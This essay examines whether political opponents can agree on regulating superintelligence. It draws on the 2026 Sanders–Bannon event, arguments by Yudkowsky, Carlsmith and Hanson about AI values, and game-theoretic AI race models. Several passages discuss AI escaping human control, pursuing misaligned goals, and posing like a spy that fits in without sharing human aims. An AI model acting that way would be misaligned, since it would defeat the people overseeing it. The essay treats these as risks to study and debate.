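# Can political opponents agree on how to regulate advanced AI?

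## The argument and the terms it uses

People who disagree about taxes, immigration and the size of government may still have to agree on rules for artificial intelligence that could escape everyone's control. According to the argument from shared humanity, political opponents can and should agree on how to regulate a superintelligence (roughly, an AI far more capable than any human), because people differ far less from one another than they all differ from it.

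On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, both called for tighter rules on AI at a conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had invited them. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon then said it would be hard to find two harder partisans than Sanders and himself, and added, "We have to rise above it" (The Straits Times, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*). The organisers had written in their schedule of "centering our common humanity" (The Daily Beast, *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*).

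The two men then recommended quite different policies. Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently, and wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital markets. He would also rather have the president act alone than wait for Congress, because he expects legislation to be complicated and slow (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

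### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, while a system that outdid the best mathematicians, military planners and political persuaders at their own work would. Sources differ on whether the term includes loss of control. The Straits Times' report defines it as AI that is more capable than any human and operates beyond human control. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines it only as AI vastly more capable than humans. Under the first definition, a superintelligence is always out of control. Under the second, someone still has to show that people would lose control of it, and a person who trusts engineers to keep control can accept every claim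 about the system's abilities and still see no common threat. The second definition is better for testing the argument because it leaves that dispute open.

A *regulatory strategy* is an aim for AI policy together with the legal instruments meant to reach it. The aim of Sanders's strategy, for example, is to prevent superintelligence, and its instruments are a federal ban and a treaty with China.

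Political opponents can agree on an aim while leaving most of the instruments open. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles backed by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. They had already signed a similar call from the institute in October 2025, as Hardin (2026) recorded in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Some of the declaration's other clauses name instruments, such as legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, but the clause on superintelligence does not specify who would impose the prohibition or what should happen if another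 country ignored it.

*Issue polarisation* is the distance between the policy preferences of opposing parties or their voters. If 80 per cent of one party's voters wanted a licence for the most powerful AI systems and 20 per cent of the other's did, the issue would be highly polarised; at 60 and 55 per cent it would hardly be polarised at all. (The figures are invented.)

*Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever their policy views. In *The origins and consequences of affective polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) describe ordinary Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded, and who avoid socialising across party lines. They treat this hostility as a newer development than division over issues. They study only the United States, so party hostility may not be as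 strong elsewhere. Dislike of the other party's politicians is a related but separate attitude, since a voter may distrust every leader on the other side and still get on well with a neighbour who votes for them.

An *elite cue* is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure to supporters about which position to take. The day before Sanders and Bannon spoke, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and a Republican voter who had never thought about superintelligence could infer the party's position from that. Bannon's speech gave much the same voters the opposite cue.

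None of these terms means the same thing as disagreement. Citizens of any democracy want different things, and they hold elections partly to decide whose wishes will prevail for the next few years. McCoy, Rahman and Somer (2018), in *Polarization and the Global Crisis of Democracy*, describe polarisation as a process in which a society's many ordinary differences increasingly line up along a single dimension, until people see politics as "Us" against "Them".

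A voter might favour low taxes, generous immigration and strict limits on AI. As long as views on these questions don't follow party lines, she has different allies on each, and an opponent on taxes may well be a partner on AI. Once they do, a stranger can guess her other two views from her view of taxes, and anyone who agrees with her about AI but votes for the other party is an enemy on everything else. In The Conversation's *Not all polarization is bad, but the US could be in trouble*, the philosopher Robert Talisse writes that when hostility to outsiders holds a group together, its members also become less tolerant of differences among themselves. If Talisse is right, partisans who join the other side on AI alone could meet with less tolerance from their own party.

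Issue polarisation can therefore be low while affective polarisation is high, or the reverse. Two parties may hold nearly the same view of superintelligence and still pass no law, because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain or wants to give it a success. Legislators who disagree sharply on the issue but get along reasonably well might manage a compromise.

### Where the argument comes from

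The idea that a large enough danger makes human quarrels look small predates worry about AI. The best-known early statement of it is about the hydrogen bomb. In Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories asked readers to set aside their feelings about Communism and think of themselves only as members of a biological species. "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest," they wrote. They believed that everyone was in equal peril and that people who understood the peril might avert it together.

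They also saw two obstacles. The word "mankind" felt vague and abstract to most people, who scarcely imagined that they and their own children were in danger. And a peacetime promise not to use hydrogen bombs would not hold once war broke out, because a side that built them would defeat a side that did not.

In December 1985, about two weeks after his first summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, Ronald Reagan told pupils at a Maryland high school that he had privately said to Gorbachev that their countries would forget "all the little local differences" between them if another species threatened the Earth. A few minutes earlier, he had called the United States and the Soviet Union "as different as any two nations can be" (Reagan Library, 1985). He could have meant both if the differences were enormous on a human scale but small compared with the difference between humans and the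 invaders. The argument from shared humanity relies on the same kind of comparison.

Reagan returned to the idea at the United Nations in September 1987, when he said he thought about "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if there were an alien threat (Reagan Library, 1987). He then asked whether an alien force was already present, and said it was war. In Chicago in May 1988, when asked what the most important need in international relations was, he answered that a power from outer space would make people discover that they had no differences at all (Reagan Library, 1988). He went on to ask why countries did not recognise nuclear weapons as such a threat and unite to get rid of them.

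In 1987 and 1988, Reagan went from predicting the effect of an imaginary danger, aliens, to pleading about a real one, nuclear weapons. He would not have needed to plead if nuclear weapons had already had the effect he expected of aliens. Still, the American and Soviet governments were making some progress, and in the 1987 speech he reported that they had agreed in principle on a treaty to eliminate an entire class of their nuclear weapons.

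Several people have since cast AI as the common threat in place of aliens. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a short forum post by Brit, quotes Reagan's 1987 line and asks whether an AI with its own aims is the alien threat he described. It also warns that the resulting unity might be less comforting than it sounds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI systems run, has made a similar argument without mentioning aliens. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that everyone is in the same boat, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it". In the same talk, he said that competition between companies and between countries made the technology's development inevitable. GZERO Media (2025), presenting a later interview with him, describes preventing an AI takeover as one of the few AI questions on which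 governments might align, since it is in everyone's interest.

The fullest appeal of this sort comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that everyone who doesn't want humanity to die out and be replaced by something bleak can cooperate to stop the race to superintelligence, whatever else they believe. They advise campaigners to keep other causes out of the effort. Their precedent is the Cold War. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, but in their telling both sides treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat, and so they were able to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation.

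### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People differ less from one another than they differ from a superintelligence.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence therefore threatens everyone more than political opponents threaten each other.
3. People who see a common threat set their smaller differences aside.
4. They can then agree on a remedy.
5. That agreement can become lasting law, within countries and between them.

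The "therefore" in premise 2 needs support, because being different from humans doesn't by itself make something dangerous. A whale is far less like a human being than a burglar is, but most people would consider the burglar more dangerous. A very different mind would be dangerous if it had great power and aims that left out human interests. Yudkowsky and Soares reach premise 2 without premise 1 in *Aligned to whom?*, another page of their supplement. They grant that people disagree enormously about right and wrong, religion and policy, and rely on a single shared interest, which is that hardly anyone wants all life on Earth destroyed. Showing that human values vary wildly therefore damages premise 1 but leaves their version of the argument more or less intact.

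Premise 2 is about the threat that exists, while premise 3 is about the threat that people see. The argument as it stands has no step from one to the other. Someone who agrees with Trump that the warnings are a hoax will not set aside political differences, even if the danger is real.

In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon got as far as premise 4. Both accepted the danger and put party aside for an afternoon. On China, they drew opposite lessons from the Cold War. Sanders cited Reagan's arms agreements with Gorbachev, and Bannon cited the containment of the Soviet Union.

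Premise 4 may not require full agreement, though. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) set out policy aims for superintelligence as directions of change from many possible starting points. They compare the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position, and its arrow indicates how someone who holds that position should adjust once superintelligence is a prospect. A socialist and a libertarian could both move towards more caution about safety, for example, and still disagree as much as before on everything else. This leaves open whether two people who share only a direction could write a statute together.

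Premise 5 adds the problems of time and enforcement. A later majority can repeal laws that an earlier one passed, and no authority above governments can hold them to a treaty. Russell and Einstein had a similar fear about promises over hydrogen bombs.

### Prediction or advice

The argument can be a prediction that opponents will agree once they see the danger, or advice that they should agree whether or not they are likely to. Reagan's remark about aliens is a prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares are giving advice, and Hinton's "ought to be able to" could be either.

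If researchers found that common dangers usually leave party hostility unchanged, that would cast doubt on the prediction but not on the advice, at least not directly, just as the high failure rate among people who try to quit smoking is no reason to keep smoking. To undermine the advice, a critic would have to show that the danger is not really shared, that for some people an opponent's victory would be about as bad, or that the remedy would do more harm than it prevented. Most of that dispute belongs under premises 1 and 2. Those premises matter less to the prediction, because people can unite against a danger that does not exist if they believe in it.

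Premises 4 and 5 matter to both readings, but more to the prediction, which needs every premise to hold. If someone gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all five would be about one in three. The advice can still be sound at those odds, or much worse ones, if the stakes are high enough and the attempt does little harm. But a campaign for a treaty that no government will sign uses up attention and goodwill that might have gone into a smaller law with a real chance of passing.

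## Whether people differ less from each other than from a superintelligence

Premise 1 doesn't specify which kind of difference it compares. People can differ in ability and in what they want. A burglar and a householder may be equally clever but want opposite things. A mother is far more capable than her two-year-old, but the child is safe with her because she wants it to do well.

Premise 2 needs evidence of a large difference in ability and separate evidence of a large difference in values. A superintelligence might turn out like the mother despite its greater ability, and a program with bizarre goals would matter little if it were only as powerful as a pocket calculator.

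### From the village idiot to Einstein

People usually picture the gap in ability as a line. The village idiot and Einstein are at opposite ends if the line shows only people, but they almost touch if it also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left and a superintelligence far to the right. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this picture. Its defenders often justify it on the grounds that the slowest and sharpest people have nearly identical brains. Some of them also concluded that AI would go from below the village idiot to above Einstein almost at once.

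Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects that inference. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. The slowest may only have a broken fuel tank, which an afternoon of tinkering could fix because the car already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one. An inventor whose home-made car is nearly as fast as that one might expect it to be much faster soon, but it may need two more centuries of engineering. A person with a severe cognitive impairment may likewise have a damaged copy of the design that Einstein had in good condition. Harmful mutations would produce a wide spread of human ability whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve by design, so engineers can learn little from the spread about how hard their job is.

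Grace's oddest example is a dead brain, which closely resembles a living one. Machines surpassed dead brains long ago, but that didn't mean they were about to surpass living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. She replied that this was her point, since similar structure on the surface isn't enough.

She agrees that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, so her objection removes one reason for believing that half of premise 1 but doesn't refute it. The objection also matters for timing, because if AI takes years to cross the human range, political opponents will first have to make rules for systems roughly as able as they are, well before the enormous gap in premise 1 opens.

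The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to place minds on a single line of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Zoologists measure many kinds of thinking but have no single measure that ranks these animals. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also forecasts that no single machine will do everything better than people, because every design involves trade-offs.

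The lack of a single scale for intelligence is a smaller problem for the definition of superintelligence than it seems. Suppose two minds are scored on each of a thousand tasks. If one scores higher on all of them, it ranks higher however anyone weights the tasks. If it scores higher on nearly all of them, someone could reverse the ranking by putting most of the weight on the exceptions, but that would be reasonable only if the exceptions were very important.

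Saying how far ahead of people a superintelligence is requires a scale, and the answer depends on the task. Nobody can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in a millisecond, so on that task people are all equal and a calculator is far ahead of them. But most people have never proved a new theorem, while a great mathematician proves dozens. The gap between two people on that task is large, and it might well exceed the gap between the mathematician and a somewhat better machine. The claim that all human differences in ability are tiny therefore holds only for some tasks.

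The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful version of Kelly's point. They accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but think any formula for reducing it to one number would be arbitrary. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might score it very differently. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and liable to make errors that few people would make, even where it is otherwise brilliant. If they are right, a silly mistake would be poor evidence that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and a high IQ test score would be weak evidence of broad abilities.

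Results from 2026 fit this description fairly well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that the gap between those tasks and open-ended ones is growing. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is an extreme case of an easily verified task, because each step either passes or fails. Research with no agreed answer is much harder to assess. When Kapoor and his colleagues first tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and they expect capabilities to keep growing quickly.

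Kelly's forecast about trade-offs has held up less well than his point about scales. A single language model now writes programs, translates and does advanced mathematics, which in 2017 took separate systems or people. AI abilities are still uneven, but that isn't altogether reassuring, because a system far above human level at breaking into computers and mediocre at running a company could do a great deal of harm without counting as a superintelligence.

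### All of humanity as a dot

Yudkowsky has a different picture for values. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, describes an enormous space containing every possible design for a mind. All the humans who have ever lived are one tiny dot in it. In this picture, "artificial intelligence" is a name for everything outside the dot, though people tend to think of AIs as a foreign tribe and wonder about its customs.

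The dot is so small because people share their biology. Everyone has the same cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. Yudkowsky thinks sexual reproduction keeps brains this similar. Children get a shuffled mixture of their parents' genes, so a complicated organ that depends on hundreds of genes would soon stop working if many people lacked some of them. People can therefore vary in height or temperament but hardly at all in their basic mental machinery, while an AI, which has no such ancestry, is not limited in this way.

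Arbital adds that if designing a mind involves a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds. Any one of them could disprove a claim about all possible minds, or prove a claim that at least one mind has some property.

Premise 1 also can't be true of every possible superintelligence. Among so many designs, some would presumably care about people a great deal, and these wouldn't be further from us than we are from each other. The premise has to be about the systems that engineers are likely to build, and we can't learn which ones those are by counting possible minds.

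Shared brain parts also do little to ensure shared values. Grace argued that the same parts can produce different abilities, and the same is true of values. People with nearly identical brains have run death camps and hidden the people who escaped from them. The dot representing humanity is small on a map of anatomy, but it might be larger on a map of what people want.

Yudkowsky argues, in a passage the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, that reality "hits back" against a wrong belief but not against a wrong goal, so a very intelligent mind would not necessarily work out what is worth wanting. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will see the bridge fall down, but an engineer who wants to build useless bridges can do it flawlessly. On this view, greater ability brings minds closer to agreement about facts but does not change their goals. Philosophers who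 believe that reason alone can discover moral truths, and that anyone who discovers them will want to act on them, would expect goals to converge more.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training will bring an AI's aims close to what its makers intended. Evolution selected people for eating what kept them alive, but they ended up wanting ice cream and artificial sweeteners. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) quotes passages from their book predicting that training will produce equally surprising preferences, in a mind almost completely unlike a human one.

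In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of their online supplement, they hope that humanity will one day live alongside strange civilisations, and they think the welfare of a mind matters even if it runs on transistors. But they fear that most possible minds would not be so tolerant in return. So the important difference is narrower than the map suggests. Whether an AI is harmless may depend more on whether it lets others live as they like than on how human its tastes are.

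### Descendants or strangers

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks AI is in the wrong place on the map. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of one's successors, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Engineers are now giving AIs human habits such as laughter, friendship, law and markets because they want machines that can deal with people. Those AIs will help build the next ones and pass the habits on.

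His other *Quillette* essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), relies less on AIs resembling humans. He still expects them to think and act roughly as humans do, because they have to fit into jobs and institutions that humans shaped. But he doesn't think shared morals are the main reason people don't rob each other. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their property. They refrain largely because the law would punish them, and because a first successful grab would make it easier for someone else to organise the next one against them. If he is right, AIs could have rather different values and still keep the peace.

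Carlsmith finds this part of Hanson's case under-argued. AIs could fit into the human economy without having human values, just as a spy can fit into an office without sharing its goals. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people adequately if AIs held most of the hard power. Votes, courts and police protect the retired people in Hanson's example, but they might not do so under a superintelligence.

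Even so, language models give Hanson some support, because their designs are not picked at random from the space of possible minds. Engineers first train them to predict a vast amount of human writing, then train them further to behave in ways that people approve of. But that writing includes the words of both saints and torturers, and a model can learn to predict what each would say without necessarily sharing the outlook of either. The later training favours one sort of character, but nobody knows how firmly that character would hold in a much more powerful system.

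Carlsmith quotes Grace's comparison to human faces, which are "fragile" in the sense that a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Learning may not produce the kind of mistake that omits a whole component.

Readers of Hanson's 2025 essay argued about whether the mistakes are predictable. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave people a rough detector for nourishing food and ice cream sets it off. Engineers might therefore foresee similar errors in AI and prevent them.

 

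Erich Grunewald raised harder cases, such as poetry, chess and monasticism, which he thought nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Engineers using Lieder's approach might be able to predict that errors will occur, but not which ones.

Premise 1 also seems to assume that there would be only one superintelligence, or that all of them would be on the same side. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts this, arguing that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but never do, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs might also divide along other lines, with people and machines on each side. Another commenter replied that the outcome for humans could be much the same if none of the AIs were reliably on their side.

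An obvious way to test how close a model's values are to people's is to put the same questions to the model and to people in many countries, then compare the answers. Even a very close match would be weaker evidence than it seems. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all approve of giving to charity, but their moral systems, taken to extremes, would lead to entirely different worlds. Surveys mostly ask about matters on which such systems agree, so similar answers can hide large differences among people as well as between people and a model.

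### Would a powerful human be any safer?

Carlsmith turns this into a challenge to the whole comparison. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal with enormous power will produce a future of almost no value.
2. The argument for step 1 doesn't depend on where the error came from or on what the mind is made of.
3. People's values also differ slightly, even after careful thought.
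4. So a human with the same power could produce a future that other people would consider almost worthless.

Invented numbers can illustrate step 1. Suppose that a good life needs both joy (J) and contact with reality (R), and that its value is J × R. An AI values only J. In ordinary life, the available options tend to improve both together, say from (1, 1) to (2, 2) to (3, 3), so the AI makes the same choices as anyone else. But if it can divide six units between J and R however it likes, it puts all six into J, and the resulting value is 6 × 0 = 0.

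Some human disagreements are of this kind. Yudkowsky thinks that a future would lose its value if people spent it in machines that fed them perfect illusions, or repeated one ideal experience forever. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with either. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most charities. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Complete egoists differ even more, since each wants everything for himself.

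Other disagreements are milder. Suppose one person values J² × R and another J × R². With six units to divide, the first would choose 4 of joy and 2 of reality, for a score of 32. If the second person decides instead, the split is 2 and 4, and the first person's score falls by half, to 16. That is a real loss but nowhere near ruin. Step 4 therefore depends on whether people leave out something that others consider essential or only weigh the same things differently. Probably both happen, and nobody knows in what proportion.

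Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that no one can trust anyone else with the future, or even a later self who has read a different book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. But he argues that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to say what makes humans different.

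Hanson makes a similar argument about future generations. He argues that if selection and training make a mind's later wishes unpredictable, the same is true of human descendants, whose culture will keep changing them. Some people told him that AI would change faster. He answered that human culture changes quickly too, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time. Carlsmith thinks that if our descendants' values really would be worthless to us, this could be a reason to worry about them too, rather than to stop worrying about AI.

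### Reflection, abundance and compromise

One argument that people differ less from each other than from a superintelligence is that they would agree if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky once proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an extremely advanced AI would do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, to the extent that their wishes then coincided. This gives the AI little guidance unless those wishes do coincide. Optimists can point to slavery, which Aristotle defended but might have rejected after a long enough conversation. Hanson thinks that competition and economic change did more than reasoning to alter values over the centuries. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, which seems fair.

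A more modest hope is that abundance would leave people with less to disagree about. Most people want health, security, a home and time with their families, and a very rich civilisation could provide all of these to everyone at little cost. Their remaining disagreements would be about what to do with the surplus. Abundance wouldn't satisfy everybody, because some people want to be richer or more admired than their neighbours, and not everyone can be. Carlsmith also asks why, if human wants can be satisfied by abundance, engineers couldn't give an AI wants that can be satisfied too.

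Compromise requires the least agreement. In the invented example, the two people could settle on 3 units of joy and 3 of reality. Each would then score 27 out of a possible 32, or about 84 per cent, without changing her mind about anything.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith defends a political version of this. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who like to spend their money on paperclips, while their neighbours collect stamps or listen to noise music. A liberal society accepts them all, so long as they respect other people's lives, property and freedom. Suppose the paperclip enthusiasts then become the most powerful group by entirely fair means, and everyone else keeps a secure "backyard" that is vast by today's standards. Carlsmith would still regret it if they turned nearly all the galaxies into paperclips, but he regards that as a very different kind of loss from being murdered.

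This is the best answer to his own challenge, I think, because it explains how people with conflicting values already live together.

Political opponents have to accept limits on what they do to each other, but they don't have to want the same world. Courts, elections and rival centres of power restrain those who won't accept such limits. Carlsmith therefore describes the AI problem as partly one of the balance of power. That isn't much comfort in itself, since a superintelligence, or a group of people who controlled one, might upset every existing balance.

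Premise 1 is much more plausible if it claims only that most political opponents want the other side to go on living, and that nobody can yet say the same of a superintelligence. The broader claim, that human values are close together by any general measure, is doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the narrower claim, because their appeal rests on a shared wish to survive.

Carlsmith has some sympathy for the appeal. He compares it to *Game of Thrones*, in which an army of the dead is marching south and the quarrelling families ought to fight it together. But he adds that casting AI as that army assumes much of what Hanson disputes.

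### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they accept that such technologies can transform a society. On their view, it would make little sense to ask whether people differ more from each other than from AI, just as it would make little sense to ask this about the electricity grid.

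They also dispute the comparison of abilities. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters for society, and that people have always gained it by using tools. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and people using AI, and that gap may be much smaller than the one between AI and an unaided Einstein. This argument is strongest while people can understand and direct what the system does. Someone who approves the output of a far more capable system without understanding it adds very little.

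Their forecast also covers speed. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that the large effects would take decades rather than months or years, because organisations have to change before they can make good use of the technology. This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for a system that escaped control. Such a system wouldn't need an organisation's permission to do damage, though it would still face physical obstacles and human defences.

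The position has become more explicitly conditional. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and he looked forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines.

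In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect human institutions to set the pace of change. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, as well as giving models the right aims, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

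So the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is now partly about a testable forecast. If AI agents began to pass the open-ended research tests they failed in 2026, the condition Narayanan attached to his own framework would be closer to being met.

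## When rivalry between people outweighs a shared danger

Reagan's thought experiment about an alien invasion relies on neither American party being able to use the aliens against the other. People unite most easily against an enemy that doesn't want human allies, but real invaders often want them. When Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital, thousands of Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, marched with him.

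An AI system has the backing of the company or government that builds it and expects to use it. It may threaten everyone if it escapes control, but if it works as intended, it serves whoever controls it, and other people may have good reason to fear them. Nobody can be sure in advance which will happen, so each competitor has to weigh its fear of AI escaping control against its fear of a rival with AI that works.

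In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most human mental work), former Pentagon official Mark Beall describes the rivalry and the shared danger as two separate races. The first is between nations, and the second is between humanity and its own creations. He thinks America must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second, and that confusing them "invites catastrophe". But developers use the same machines in both races, so a bigger training run that puts its owner further ahead of rivals may also bring everyone closer to a system that nobody can control.

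### A race to build it first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

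For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7 scores 0.2. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

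Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, so all n teams choose the same s. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

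The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

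Nobody knows the real values of μ or e, so these figures are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is still informative. Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams gamble under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

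The race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, which surprised the researchers. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the second, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by going just below 0.4. Overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would overtake. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4, at which point overtaking and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team. The leader still wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

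Every team in this model thinks a disaster is at least as bad as a rival's victory, so the model assumes premise 2, yet the teams still cut corners. This is consistent because cutting corners makes disaster somewhat more likely and defeat somewhat less likely, and no team has to choose between certain disaster and certain defeat. Similarly, a driver may overtake on a bend to catch a ferry even though he thinks dying is worse than missing it.

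Armstrong and his colleagues left enmity above 1 out of their model. Enmity that high would describe people who prefer disaster to seeing a rival win, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Premise 2 is false for those people.

### Races that last for years

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states choose in every period. Each can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Enmity again runs from 0 to 1, and greater enmity either increases the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

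In the model, the dangerous competitor is often a state slightly behind the leader. If enmity is high, it gambles on a technology it barely understands, because that is its best chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A state that is very far behind tends to give up, because even a gamble is unlikely to put it ahead.

Making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above that, the laggard holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. Engineers who reduced the chance from 21 per cent to 16 per cent could increase the overall risk, because both states would then deploy. Partial safety improvements might create the same problem for a coalition held together by fear.

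Openness looks safer in later models than in the 2013 one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its work can build a big lead before the other responds. Information can help in a long race by exposing cheating, but teams that move only once can use it only to see how close their rivals are. Real companies adjust their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for them.

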